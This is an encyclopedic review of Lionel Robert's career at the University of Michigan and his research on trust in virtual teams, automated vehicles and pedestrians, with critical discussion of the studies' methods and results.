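# Lionel Robert: career and research on trust in teammates, automated vehicles and robots

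## Career from information systems to robotics at Michigan

Lionel P. Robert Jr. is a professor at the University of Michigan who studies trust where technology connects people or takes a person's place. His subjects include teammates who rarely meet, automated vehicles, which do some or all of the driving themselves, and robots that work alongside people or guard buildings. His University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI) faculty profile, *Lionel Robert*, lists professorships at UMSI and in robotics at the College of Engineering. He also directs the Michigan Autonomous Vehicle Research Intergroup Collaboration (MAVRIC), a research group on automated vehicles.

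Robert's doctorate is in information systems, the business-school discipline that studies how people and organisations use computing. Its researchers might ask why a firm's staff ignore a new database, or whether a team that meets only by video shares what its members know. They mostly use surveys and experiments, and take much of their theory from psychology and management. Robert now does much of his work in human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people perceive, use and work with robots. HRI has more engineers, but a typical experiment also puts people in front of a machine, or a simulation of one, and measures what they do and report. The two fields share many methods, so his change of field was smaller than it might seem from his job titles.

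Robert writes in the profile that his earlier research concerned teamwork with technology, and that a more accurate label now is "collaboration through and with technology". People collaborate through technology when it carries messages between them, as email does, and with technology when the machine itself does part of the job. The profile divides his current interests into online collaboration, human-robot collaboration (which includes automated vehicles) and the sharing economy, where he studies how strangers come to trust one another on a digital platform.

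### Degrees and academic posts

Robert earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Louisiana at Lafayette in 1995, a master's from Clemson University in 1997 and a second master's from Lafayette in 2000. At Indiana University in Bloomington, he began studying people who work together through computers, and earned a master's in business in 2005 and a PhD in information systems in 2006. His honours include two fellowships for doctoral students, one of them from the KPMG foundation. He also spent ten years on active and reserve duty as a transportation officer in the US Army, according to *Lionel Robert*, a short biography from the University of Michigan.

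His first academic post was in a business school, where his discipline is usually based. He taught at the University of Arkansas's Walton College of Business from 2006 to 2011, first as a visiting assistant professor and then as an assistant professor of information systems, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Lionel Robert appointed to new associate deanship at UMSI* (2022). His honours from those years include three commendations for teaching as a new faculty member.

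In 2011 he moved to UMSI as an assistant professor. An information school mixes disciplines more freely than a business school does. Robert's colleagues at UMSI include Erin Krupka, an experimental behavioural economist, and Paul Resnick, a pioneer of recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on other users' ratings. Robert became a tenured associate professor in 2017. On 19 May 2022 the university's governing Board of Regents approved his promotion to full professor, effective 1 September. The other five UMSI faculty promoted in that round rose from assistant to associate professor, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Board of Regents approve 6 UMSI faculty for promotions* (2022).

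### The robotics appointment

Robert's work on vehicles drew public attention before he held a professorship in robotics. After a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, reporters came to him for explanation. In *Road Bots*, an alumni profile published after the crash, he told Clemson World why automating driving had proved harder than engineers expected. He said that "driving is an incredibly social activity" and that people routinely break the rules, although traffic laws and painted lines made it look like a natural task for an algorithm. If he is right, automated driving needs people who study social behaviour as well as people who build sensors, and studying that behaviour has roughly been his role at Michigan.

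The university was expanding its robotics programme during the same years, and in 2018 it set up the cross-departmental Michigan Robotics Institute. By late 2021 the institute had 27 core faculty from 12 departments and 42 affiliates, according to the University of Michigan Board of Regents' *Department of Robotics, College of Engineering*, the proposal on which the board voted. Annual research spending by robotics faculty had nearly tripled in five years, from $5.6 million to $16.0 million, and the graduate programme had 158 students. The proposal lists human-robot interaction first among the institute's research interests, ahead of legged robots and artificial intelligence. Robert's website describes him as core faculty of Michigan Robotics, while the university's short biography lists him as an affiliate of the institute. Neither page is dated, and both descriptions may have been correct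 at different times.

On 9 December 2021 the Regents approved a separate Department of Robotics. McAlpine (2021), writing for the university in *U-M founds first robotics department among top 10 engineering schools*, reported that it was the first at any of the ten leading American engineering schools. The College of Engineering had argued that employers could not find enough trained roboticists and that an undergraduate major would help supply them. It wanted a department to house the undergraduate and graduate degrees, while the institute stayed open as a resource for roboticists across the campus. Michigan Robotics named Dawn Tilbury, an engineer who had held a senior post at the National Science Foundation, as the department's first chair. Tilbury has written papers with Robert.

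Robert became a professor in the robotics department after September 2022, though the exact date is uncertain. The University of Michigan Board of Regents' *Summary of Personnel Actions* (2022) listed his only other title as professor of information when the board approved a deanship for him in September 2022. Three engineering colleagues, Cynthia Chestek, Necmiye Ozay and Leia Stirling, received additional appointments in robotics from 1 January 2023, but Robert was not among them. The department's directory entry, Michigan Robotics' *Lionel Robert*, now lists him as a professor in both information and robotics, with interests including automated vehicles and teleoperation, the control of a robot from a distance.

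In *Lionel Robert*, his profile at the university's data science institute, MIDAS, Robert introduces himself as an HRI researcher, which shows how far his description of himself has moved. He writes about machine learning, computer vision and simulation platforms for testing a robot's behaviour before deployment. The emphasis on tools suits an audience of data scientists, but his studies of trust depend mainly on experiments and questionnaires with human participants, much as information systems research does.

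### MAVRIC

MAVRIC's members come from the School of Information, the Robotics Department, the departments of mechanical engineering and of industrial and operations engineering, and the university's Transportation Research Institute. Its address is in the robotics building on the engineering campus. The group's website does not list a founding date.

The group's mix of members reflects the questions it studies. For example, an experiment on whether a driver will let a car take over needs someone who can make a simulator or test vehicle behave in a set way, and someone who can measure the driver's state of mind. Industrial and operations engineers often do the second job by studying workload, attention and error.

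Three sponsors have paid for MAVRIC's research: the US Army's Tank Automotive Research, Development and Engineering Center, which works on military ground vehicles; the Toyota Research Institute; and Mcity. Mcity, which grew out of the university's Mobility Transformation Center, is a partnership between the university and industry that runs a test site for automated vehicles in Ann Arbor. All three sponsors have a practical interest in people being willing to use automated vehicles. This helps to explain why the group has studied how a vehicle can gain trust more often than when a driver ought to withhold it, though it is no reason to discount the group's results.

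### The associate deanship

For a year from 2021, Robert worked in the UMSI dean's office as an adjunct administrator, helping Tiffany Veinot, then an associate dean, run faculty promotion and review. On 23 August 2022 the interim dean, Elizabeth Yakel, announced that he would become associate dean for faculty development and faculty affairs, a new post. The job covered tenure and promotion reviews, mentoring programmes and faculty policies, and came with a seat on the dean's advisory committee. Robert said his priorities included career development, recruitment, retention, and diversity and inclusion.

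The Regents approved a two-year term for Robert, from 1 September 2022 to 31 August 2024. Whether he served all of it is unclear. His current UMSI profile lists the two professorships and no deanship. Krupka's appointment as associate dean for faculty in July 2023, recorded in the University of Michigan School of Information's *UMSI associate professor Erin Krupka appointed associate dean for faculty* (2023), is no evidence that he stepped down early. Her duties overlapped with his, but she succeeded Veinot. The University of Michigan Board of Regents' *Summary of Personnel Actions* (2023) shows Veinot still in that office in February 2023, five months into Robert's term, so the two posts existed at the same time. In January, Yakel had attributed the succession to Veinot's coming sabbatical, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Erin Krupka appointed adjunct administrator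 in the dean's office* (2023).

### Funding, publications and honours

In announcing the deanship, the school called Robert "prolific" and credited him with a book, 28 journal papers, 11 conference papers and two book chapters. It said he had raised $1.8 million in research money since becoming an associate professor, enough in its judgement to support a large research group. That averages about $360,000 a year over the five years from 2017 to 2022. The figures are useful, but the praise deserves some caution, because a university makes the case for people it promotes or appoints and has no reason to dwell on weak papers or failed grant applications.

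Professional societies in several disciplines have recognised Robert. The PhD Project's *Lionel Robert, Jr*, a profile in his own words, lists him as a distinguished member of the Association for Computing Machinery and the Association for Information Systems. He is a senior member of the engineering society IEEE and of INFORMS, the society for operations research. His UMSI profile also lists a Carnegie fellowship for junior faculty and three nominations or honourable mentions for best-paper awards.

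In its profile of Robert, the school invites applications from doctoral students in all three of his areas, and students have carried out much of the group's work on robots. Robert told *Clemson World* that he tells students "the answer isn't in the back of the book" when they start on a question that nobody has settled.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Robert has used the same definition of trust for teammates, vehicles and robots. The management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed it in 1995 for people in organisations. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions without being able to monitor or control them. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters, and will be worse off if the other party does not do it.

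Suppose two parents leave their small son with a babysitter and go to a restaurant across town. They are vulnerable because the boy could come to harm, and they can neither see what the babysitter is doing nor step in. They would need less trust if they stayed in the next room or watched the house through a camera on a phone, since they could correct a mistake before it did much damage.

The definition makes trust a state of mind, distinct from any act that may follow from it. The parents might trust the babysitter completely and still stay at home because they are tired. They might also have serious doubts and go out anyway, because both have to work a night shift and nobody else is free. Similarly, some people in an experiment may use a machine without trusting it, so recording only whether they use it is not enough to measure trust. Researchers therefore often ask participants about their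 trust as well as observing what they do, although questionnaires have their own weaknesses.

Trustworthiness, as distinct from trust, refers to the qualities of the other party on which people base their trust. Mayer and colleagues named three such qualities, ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is competence at the task, such as the babysitter knowing what to do if the boy chokes. Integrity means keeping to principles that the parents accept, such as arriving on time and telling them honestly how the evening went. Benevolence is goodwill towards the boy and his parents, beyond any interest in being paid. A person can be strong in one quality and weak in another. A kind and honest teenager may panic in an emergency, and a skilled and scrupulous nurse may be indifferent to the child. Ability also depends on the task, so an excellent babysitter may be a terrible driver. Two sets of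 parents with the same information about the same babysitter may still decide differently, because some people are generally more willing to trust others, a trait Mayer and colleagues called the propensity to trust.

Ability applies easily to machines, since a car either brakes in time or doesn't. Integrity and benevolence are harder to apply, because a car has no principles or goodwill. A person who rates a robot as benevolent may be judging the company that built it, reacting to a friendly voice, or briefly treating the machine as a person.

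## Trust among people who work together at a distance

Before he studied cars or robots, Robert studied virtual teams, whose members work together mainly through communication technology and often from different places. His 2006 dissertation at Indiana was *Social Capital and Knowledge Integration in Virtual Teams*. Neurotree, an online academic family tree, lists his adviser as Alan Dennis, a professor of information systems who studies how groups use computers to share ideas and make decisions. They went on publishing together about teams for more than a decade. Manju Ahuja of the University of Louisville and Yu-Ting Caisy Hung, who also earned her doctorate at Indiana, each wrote several papers with Robert.

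### Social capital and shared knowledge

A team usually exists because no single member knows everything the job requires. It benefits only if members share what they know and use what they hear, which Robert calls knowledge integration. Groups often do this badly, and text chat can make it harder because people have to read, think and type at once and can easily overlook a message. Robert, Dennis and Ahuja (2008) asked in *Social Capital and Knowledge Integration in Digitally Enabled Teams* whether good working relationships make up for this difficulty.

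Social capital means the resources people have through their relationships, and the paper divides it into three kinds. Structural capital is the pattern of contact in a team. A team has more of it when members deal with one another often and no one or two people dominate. Relational capital is the quality of the relationships, made up of trust, norms of teamwork, a sense of obligation and identification with the team. Cognitive capital is a shared understanding of the task. A team of old friends could have plenty of relational capital but little cognitive capital if they disagree completely about how to do the job.

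The experiment used 46 teams of three to five business students who had worked together for at least six weeks and would continue afterwards. Each team acted twice as a university admissions committee, choosing six of ten applicants. The researchers gave some facts about the applicants to every member and others to only one, so a team that didn't pool its facts would probably choose badly. Each team did one task around a table and the other by text chat from separate rooms, and half the teams started with the chat. Two raters counted how many of the privately held facts members mentioned, and how many of those a teammate then took up. The researchers scored the teams' choices against those of two admissions officers.

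Teams that integrated more knowledge made better decisions, with a path coefficient of 0.592. A path coefficient estimates how many standard deviations the outcome changes when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same. Relational capital (0.359) and cognitive capital (0.483) both predicted knowledge integration. Structural capital had no significant effect overall (0.075), but both it and cognitive capital mattered more over chat than face to face. Relational capital, which includes trust, mattered about equally in both settings. Chat was a handicap mainly for teams with little structural or cognitive capital, and it had no measurable harmful effect by itself.

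Robert and colleagues concluded that a shared history helps a virtual team only because it gives members a chance to build social capital. The result for cognitive capital doesn't quite support this conclusion. The teams had never judged applicants together before, and the researchers measured cognitive capital by comparing how much weight each member privately gave to criteria such as grades and test scores. Teams that scored well may simply have had members who already thought alike. The study also provides little evidence about trust, because only one of its four questions on relational capital concerned it.

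### Swift trust and knowledge-based trust

Robert, Dennis and Hung (2009) dealt with trust directly in *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust…*. Researchers in the 1990s had found high trust in virtual teams from the start, even though members may never have met and see little of one another's work. Most theorists had described trust as growing when people watch how someone behaves and find them reliable, which implied that such teams would begin with very little.

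The paper proposed that people form two kinds of trust at different stages. They form swift trust before they know anything about how the other person behaves, so they rely on their general disposition to trust and on whatever category they put the stranger in, such as a profession, a gender or "people like me". Once they have seen enough behaviour, they form knowledge-based trust by judging the person's ability, integrity and benevolence. Their disposition and the stranger's category should then stop mattering, although the first judgement may still affect how they interpret what they see.

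The model also separates trusting belief, the opinion that a teammate is reliable, from trusting intention, the willingness to give that teammate responsibility. Trusting intention is closer to the definition of trust Robert takes from Mayer and colleagues. Perceived risk, here the chance that the project will go wrong, comes between belief and intention. The researchers expected people to see more risk in a team that works by e-mail, and so to be less willing to rely on its members.

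The participants were 203 business students with an average age of 22, who each spent about 45 minutes at a computer in a cubicle. They began by reporting which image they saw first in eight optical illusions by M. C. Escher. The researchers called this a test of perceptual style and told every student, regardless of their answers, that the result was "grounding-oriented". The sham test was meant to give each student a group to belong to, with no history or stereotypes attached.

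The students then read about Tom, Jane and Peter, three management students about to build a website for a class. Their descriptions were nearly identical, except that Tom was also grounding-oriented while Jane and Peter were "figural-oriented". The computer randomly assigned each student either a version in which the team met in person or one in which its members attended different universities and used only e-mail. Students rated the project's riskiness and their trust in each character. Because they knew nothing yet about anyone's behaviour, the trust ratings measured swift trust.

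The students then received a transcript of the team's two weeks of work, with the same words presented either as meetings or as e-mails. Peter is a good programmer, but he misses his deadlines, and the night before the project is due he leaves to take his girlfriend to a sports event. Jane does what she promised, though not very well, and admits the project isn't a priority for her. Tom forgets a job he agreed to do and struggles with the database, but he worries about everyone's grade and offers to finish the work. The researchers wrote the characters so that Peter would rank highest on ability, Jane on integrity and Tom on benevolence, and the students' ratings followed that pattern.

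Finally, the students imagined joining the same three people on a new project and rated risk and trust again. The new project would count for 15 per cent of their own grade but 5 per cent of their teammates' grades, so they would have more to lose than the people they were relying on. The table gives Robert and colleagues' path coefficients for both sets of ratings.

| Predictor and outcome | Before behaviour was known | After behaviour was known |
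|---|---|---|
| Disposition to trust → trusting belief | 0.317 | 0.034 (not significant) |
| Bias towards own group → trusting belief | 0.132 | 0.025 (not significant) |
| Ability → trusting belief | – | 0.422 |
| Integrity → trusting belief | – | 0.298 |
| Benevolence → trusting belief | – | 0.138 |
| E-mail instead of meetings → perceived risk | 0.566 | 0.251 |
| Trusting belief minus perceived risk → trusting intention | 0.372 | 0.555 |
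| Earlier trusting intention → later trusting intention | – | 0.217 |

The shift between the two columns matches the model's prediction. Disposition and group bias both influenced trusting belief at first, but neither had a significant effect once students had read the transcript. The group effect was small, though it is surprising that a label based on a few optical illusions had any effect. Robert and colleagues suggested that real categories such as race or occupation might have a much larger effect.

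Ability had the largest effect in the second stage and benevolence the smallest. The paper's explanation is that in a short project, getting the work done matters more than kindness. The wording of the questionnaire may also have contributed, because one of the three questions on trusting belief asked whether the student saw any reason to doubt the character's competence, which is very close to asking about ability.

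Students who had been willing to rely on a character at the start were still somewhat more willing at the end. The paper attributes this to people's tendency to notice evidence that confirms their first impressions. But the students had answered the same questions less than an hour earlier, and some may just have wanted to give consistent answers.

Robert and colleagues had participants read scenarios, known as vignettes, rather than work in teams or send e-mails, so that everyone saw exactly the same behaviour. Vignettes also let students imagine a familiar situation, and made it easier for them to answer frankly about group bias than questions about real people would have. To address the concern that people react differently to imaginary events, the paper cites a meta-analysis of how people respond to explanations for decisions, in which the average correlation was 0.34 in vignette studies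 and 0.33 in others.

That is some reassurance, though about a different subject. Trust involves vulnerability, and no student could get a worse grade because Peter went out for the evening. This problem is less serious for swift trust, since many virtual teams begin in roughly the same way, with people reading a few lines about a stranger, than it is for the second stage. Students who read the e-mail version got the same complete record as everyone else, whereas members of a real virtual team may wait days for a reply and not know whether a colleague is lazy, ill or offline. The experiment therefore can't show whether people take longer to form knowledge-based trust at a distance, and the paper leaves that question to later research. The students also weren't let down themselves by someone they trusted, a situation Robert later studied with robots.

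The paper's weakest conclusion is that e-mail makes people less willing to trust. Students saw more risk in the e-mail version, but perceived risk was almost unrelated to trusting intention, with correlations of −0.069 before the transcript and −0.060 after it. The correlation between the e-mail condition and trusting intention was −0.145 at first and 0.003 later.

Robert and colleagues reached their conclusion by subtracting perceived risk from trusting belief and using the difference to predict trusting intention. (The paper describes the subtraction the wrong way round, presumably by mistake.) They chose this method because Mayer and colleagues had argued that people compare the two, and take a risk on someone when their trust exceeds the risk they see. Entering trust and risk as separate predictors would not have tested that idea, so they had a fair reason to calculate the difference.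 But a difference can predict an outcome well even when one of its parts contributes nothing. Trusting belief alone had correlations of 0.406 and 0.716 with trusting intention, so it could account for nearly all of the result.

The reported significance levels are also probably too favourable, because each student rated three characters and the analysis treated all 609 ratings as separate cases. According to the paper, its method, partial least squares, doesn't require independent cases. But three ratings from one person tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than ratings from three people. This matters most for small effects such as that of the group label. The change from disposition and category to observed behaviour is large enough that it would probably still appear in a stricter analysis.

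### Monitoring

Besides relying on trust, many teams and their managers cope with distance by checking on the work. In *Monitoring and Trust in Virtual Teams*, Robert (2016) examined how this monitoring changes the value of trust in 57 virtual teams. He distinguished cognitive trust, which rests on a judgement of competence, from affective trust, which rests on emotion. He also distinguished internal monitoring, by team members, from external monitoring, by somebody outside the team.

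Cognitive trust had a strong positive relationship with project performance, and both kinds of monitoring weakened that relationship. A likely reason is that monitoring partly substitutes for trust. Someone who can see that a colleague has finished a report has less need to trust that it was done.

Affective trust was associated with better performance when internal monitoring was high, but with worse performance when external monitoring was high. Perhaps teammates who like each other unite against an outsider, to the detriment of the project. The associations alone can't establish that, and managers should be cautious about treating them as a rule.

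Robert returned to the subject in *Behavior‒Output Control Theory, Trust and Social Loafing in Virtual Teams* (2020), a study of 272 information technology employees in 39 virtual teams. Social loafing means putting in less effort because one is part of a group. It can spread, since people who suspect their colleagues of slacking often cut back to avoid being exploited. People working at a distance have little evidence to correct that suspicion, though monitoring can provide some. Trust can make them willing to work without it. Robert found that monitoring and trust reduced loafing, both separately and jointly. Earlier research on loafing in virtual teams had relied on students, mostly in brainstorming exercises, so the use of working teams is a strength of the study.

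### Text communication in diverse teams

If people judge strangers partly by category, diverse teams might work better over text, which hides faces and voices. Many researchers had expected this, although the evidence was mixed. In *Differences are Different* (2018), Robert, Dennis and Ahuja reported that the effect depended on the kind of diversity. They compared 23 teams that discussed an admissions task face to face with 23 that used text chat.

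Over chat, racially diverse teams shared more knowledge than racially uniform ones (a slope of 0.31) and integrated more of it (0.34). Face to face, racial diversity made no significant difference. Teams with a more even mix of men and women shared more knowledge (0.32) and integrated more of it (0.34) face to face, but over chat they shared less (−0.27) and integrated less (−0.31). The link between integrating knowledge well and making good decisions was also stronger over chat.

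Robert and colleagues proposed that the result for race arose because members of minorities feel less isolated when everyone's contributions look alike on a screen. They based their explanation for gender on earlier research in which men behaved more aggressively online and women in mixed groups wrote less. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them. Raters scored each team's discussion as a whole, so the scores don't show who spoke up or fell silent. Chat also couldn't conceal anyone's race or gender, because the software displayed names and the members already knew each other.

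About 96 per cent of the participants were white or Asian, so the findings on race may not apply to other groups. The paper has the same number of teams, recruits and finishers as the 2008 study, and the same share of women and average age, so the two papers probably draw on one experiment. If so, the later paper doesn't independently confirm the earlier one's findings. With only 23 teams in each setting, a few unusual teams could have shifted the slopes considerably.

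Robert and colleagues nevertheless recommended meetings, video or audio for teams with a mix of men and women. For racially diverse teams, even those that share an office, they recommended some use of text. They could suggest only a mixture of media for the many teams that are diverse in both ways.

These students had worked together for at least six weeks. According to the 2009 model, that should have been long enough for them to judge one another by behaviour instead of by category, yet race and gender were still associated with how well they shared knowledge. This doesn't refute the model, because the 2018 paper didn't measure trust, and people may hold back in a discussion for reasons other than distrust. But it may be easier to set categories aside when reading about three invented students than when working in a real team.

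## Trust between people and automated vehicles

An unreliable teammate usually does damage over days or weeks, but an unreliable car can do it in seconds, so the driver has to judge when it is safe to stop watching the road. That judgement depends on the kind of automation, which the engineering society SAE International sorts into levels. At level 3 the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request, while at level 4 it can complete a trip without anyone's help, within the conditions it is built for. Pedestrians never chose to deal with the car, and there may be no driver whose face they can read to judge whether it will stop.

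Trusting a car is different from relying on it, which here means letting it drive. Researchers call it overtrust when people trust a machine more than its abilities warrant, and undertrust when they trust it less than that. A driver who overtrusts a car may miss a hazard that it can't handle, and one who undertrusts it loses much of its benefit.

Robert's vehicle studies use both Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust and one that John Lee and Katrina See proposed for automation in 2004. Lee and See described trust as an attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. To measure trust, Robert's group adapted a questionnaire by Bonnie Muir, an early researcher on trust in machines, in which people rate how competent, predictable and dependable a machine is. These ratings are closer to a measure of trustworthiness than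 of willingness to be vulnerable, so people who rate a car highly might still not take their eyes off the road.

### Situational awareness and a second task

*Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen et al., 2019) examines how a semi-automated car could help drivers do something else well. Most earlier research had treated anything else the driver does as a distraction. Luke Petersen wrote the paper with Robert, Dawn Tilbury and X. Jessie Yang, an industrial and operations engineer who has worked on many of Robert's vehicle studies. They expected drivers to trust a car more if it supported their situational awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next.

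Thirty drivers with an average age of 25.7 used a three-screen driving simulator while wearing an eye tracker and a heart-rate monitor. The simulated car kept its lane at 70 mph and could brake in an emergency, but it couldn't steer around a stopped vehicle. On a touchscreen beside them, the drivers searched for a letter Q among many Os. They earned a point for each Q they found, and lost 15 points for getting within 250 feet of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes and 25 for a collision or emergency stop. The highest scorers won cash.

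Each driver made three trips of about ten minutes and met four stopped vehicles on each, two or three of them in the car's own lane. On one trip the car gave no messages. On another, a voice said "Stopped vehicle ahead" five seconds before the car would reach the stopped vehicle. On the third, the warning came slightly earlier and the voice then added either "No action needed" or "Take control now".

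| Average for each trip | No message | Warning only | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported trust | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18.0% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Time from vehicle appearing to driver taking control | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s |
| Distance from stopped vehicle before changing lanes | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m |

Both kinds of message raised trust and cut the time drivers spent looking at the road by about a third. Adding an instruction made no significant difference to either. Heart rate didn't differ significantly between the trips.

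Petersen and colleagues also treated a late takeover as a sign of trust, and by that measure drivers trusted the car least when they heard only the warning. This reading is doubtful, because drivers may have learned to wait for their cue. On the trip with only the warning, it came about nine seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared, and drivers had on average taken control a second before they heard it. On the trip with instructions, they took control about a second after the voice told them to.

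The result for the second task is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Drivers found about 145 letters per trip, and neither the messages nor trust had a significant effect on that number when the researchers entered them as separate predictors. Trust was associated with better performance mainly when drivers also received instructions (an interaction coefficient of 3.83), and finding letters quickly may have led drivers to trust the car more, rather than the reverse. Four in five participants had never used adaptive cruise control, and people who use driver assistance every day may respond differently.

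### Explanations before and after an action

Earlier studies had mixed results on whether people trust a car more when it explains itself. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), a team led by Na Du, including Haspiel, Robert, Tilbury, Yang and Qiaoning Zhang, suspected that the effect depended on when the explanation came. They tested 32 people, 11 of them women, in a real Nissan Versa surrounded by projection screens. The setup simulated a level 4 automated car, and participants never had to take over.

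Each participant took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events in each. On one drive the car gave no explanations. On another, a male voice explained each action seven seconds beforehand, for example "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead", and on another it did so within a second afterwards. On the remaining drive, the voice gave the reason for each action and then asked permission, and the car didn't act if the participant refused.

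Participants trusted the car most when the explanation came before the action. Going by the published test statistic (*F* = 4.81), the four conditions account for about 13 per cent of the variation in trust ratings that remains after allowing for some people being more trusting than others. Trust was not significantly higher with an explanation than without one when the researchers averaged the drives with explanations before and after the action. Anxiety and mental workload didn't differ significantly across the four drives either.

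Participants gave lower trust ratings to the car that asked permission than to the car that announced its plans, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the one that asked. They also rated it as less intelligent, perhaps because it seemed unable to decide for itself. However, when participants ranked all four drives by trust, the two cars ranked about equally. Du and colleagues suggested that the participants' idea of trust may differ from the one in the questionnaire.

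Robert explained the main result by saying that "humans build trust off of expectations", according to the University of Michigan Robotics Institute's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers*. That fits the data, but some of the difference in trust may come from the events themselves, because the paper lists different ones for each condition. Participants who heard explanations afterwards met a truck that had stopped abruptly, while those who heard them beforehand met an oversized vehicle and heavy traffic. A real car also can't give seven seconds' notice of a swerve it has to make at once, so the advice to explain first applies mainly to planned manoeuvres.

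### Estimating a driver's trust in real time

A car can't keep asking its driver to fill in a questionnaire, so it needs another way to detect trust if it is to respond to it. Hebert Azevedo-Sa, working with Robert, Tilbury, Yang and others, published a method in 2021 that infers trust from what drivers do. It treats trust as a number from 0 to 100 that changes whenever the car warns of an obstacle or fails to. The basic equation is:

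*T*(*k*+1) = *a* × *T*(*k*) + *b*₁ × *L*(*k*) + *b*₂ × *F*(*k*) + *b*₃ × *M*(*k*) + *u*(*k*)

Here *T* is trust and *k* is the event number. *L*, *F* and *M* stand for a correct alarm, a false alarm and a missed obstacle. For each event, the one that occurred equals 1 and the others equal 0, so each *b* is how much that kind of event changes trust. The coefficient *a* sets how much earlier trust carries over, and *u* is random variation.

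The model then links trust to three things the car can record between events: the share of time the driver looks at a second task, the share of time the automation is on, and how fast the driver scores points on that task. In the model, each rises in proportion to trust, with random noise.

A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something that can't be observed directly, combines the two parts. After each event, it uses the equation to predict the driver's new level of trust, then calculates what behaviour that level should produce. It compares this with the driver's actual behaviour and adjusts the estimate. For example, a false alarm might lower the estimate from 60 to a predicted 57. If the driver then spends so much time on the second task that a trust level of 67 would fit better, the new estimate might be 61. The noisier the behaviour usually is, the less the filter adjusts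 the estimate.

To find the values in the equations, the researchers had 80 people, with an average age of 25, complete two simulated drives of 12 events each. The car had level 3 automation, and the second task was again a search for Qs. For a quarter of the participants, the car made no mistakes. For the rest, four events on each drive were false alarms, misses or a mixture. Drivers reported after each event whether their trust had risen or fallen, and completed a questionnaire at the end of the drive that measured their overall level of trust.

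The researchers used 76 drivers to fit the model and the other four to test it, which is too few for a serious test. The typical error was below 10 points for one of the four and below 20 for the others. The model is probably accurate enough to tell a confident driver from a wary one. It is less useful for detecting that a driver has lost trust after one failure, because the researchers scaled the reports so that a single event could change trust by at most six points.

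One driver's results show how hard it is to separate trust from reliance. After a false alarm, this driver reported less trust but used the automation more, looked at the second task more and scored higher on it, so the estimate of trust went up. The researchers took this as support for measuring behaviour. But drivers could earn a bonus of up to $35 on the second task, so this driver may have relied on the car more to earn money, despite trusting it less. The method also can't show whether trust is justified. For that, the car would need data on its own reliability, including which obstacles it had missed, and the researchers assumed it had this data.

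They recognised that one set of values wouldn't suit every driver, and the later *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) addresses this by grouping drivers whose trust changes in similar ways. Other researchers have used signals from the body, which Azevedo-Sa's team had avoided because the sensors can be intrusive. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) reported good predictions, though not yet good enough for real use. Researchers at Cranfield University and Jaguar Land Rover were still studying such signals in 2026, when Li, Hu and colleagues published *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026), which cites the Michigan model, covers drivers' mental states more broadly.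 Set-based methods generally give a range of possible states rather than a single best estimate.

### Pedestrians, traffic signals and driving style

Suresh Kumaar Jayaraman led the group's main study of people outside the car, *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues, 2019). The team reasoned that pedestrians trust a car when they can predict what it will do. Without a driver to look at, pedestrians can predict its behavior from the way it moves or from a traffic signal requiring it to stop.

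Thirty people, 28 of them students, wore a virtual-reality headset and walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. Their task was to carry three balls, one at a time, across a two-lane street, which meant crossing six times. The task gave them a reason to cross without drawing attention to how they crossed. The cars were empty, approached at 35 mph and left gaps of three or five seconds. Each participant met defensive, normal and aggressive driving, with and without a signal. The aggressive cars reacted later to pedestrians. All the cars would stop for someone in the road, but the researchers didn't tell participants this.

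Trust was higher with a traffic signal (a coefficient of 0.53) and lower when the driving seemed more aggressive (−0.17). The signal also weakened the effect of aggressive driving (an interaction of 0.38), presumably because people expected even an aggressive car to obey a red light. However, the figures for aggression are based on participants' ratings of the driving, not on the style the researchers programmed. Someone who distrusted the cars for another reason might also have rated them as more aggressive, so the −0.17 doesn't isolate the effect of driving style.

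The researchers also reported that people who trusted the cars more crossed closer to them and spent more time jaywalking. Jayaraman called this overtrust and warned that it could lead to accidents, according to the University of Michigan Robotics Institute's *How can pedestrians trust autonomous vehicles*. The evidence for overtrust is weak. This part of the analysis used the average trust in each of the six conditions, and trust was higher in conditions with a signal. Crossing on a red pedestrian light counted as jaywalking, which presumably could happen only where there was a signal. People can also safely walk close to cars that have stopped at a signal. The signal, rather than trust, could therefore explain both results, as well as the researchers' unexpected finding that higher trust went with longer waits.

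Jayaraman and colleagues suggested that a car might estimate a pedestrian's trust and drive more aggressively if that trust was too high. This is a bad idea because it would lower trust by making the car harder to predict, and could frighten a pedestrian who had judged the car correctly.

Later virtual-reality work has complicated the result for signals. In *Virtual reality study on pedestrians' perceived trust*, pedestrians received explicit messages from the vehicle or the roadside. Their trust averaged 5.1 without traffic lights, but 4.7 and 4.6 with them. The researchers suggested that people had too many things to look at. A signal may therefore increase trust when it is the clearest information available, but reduce it when pedestrians have other displays to watch. *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) addressed another limit of the Michigan study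 by including cars that negotiate with pedestrians and cars that don't yield to them.

### Matching a car's voice to its passenger

The sound of a voice can affect trust, as can what it says. Zhang, now at Arizona State University, led a study with Yang and Robert on whether people trust a car more when its voice resembles their own. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Sound familiar* (2025) describes an online experiment in which more than 300 American drivers watched six short videos of a self-driving car whose voice explained its actions, and rated their trust after each.

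The researchers measured cognitive and affective trust separately, as Robert had done for virtual teams. Both kinds of trust were higher when the voice matched the participant's gender as well as traditional gender roles. Matching gender alone mainly raised affective trust, and similarity in age also mattered mainly for affective trust. The announcement gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much matching voices would raise trust.

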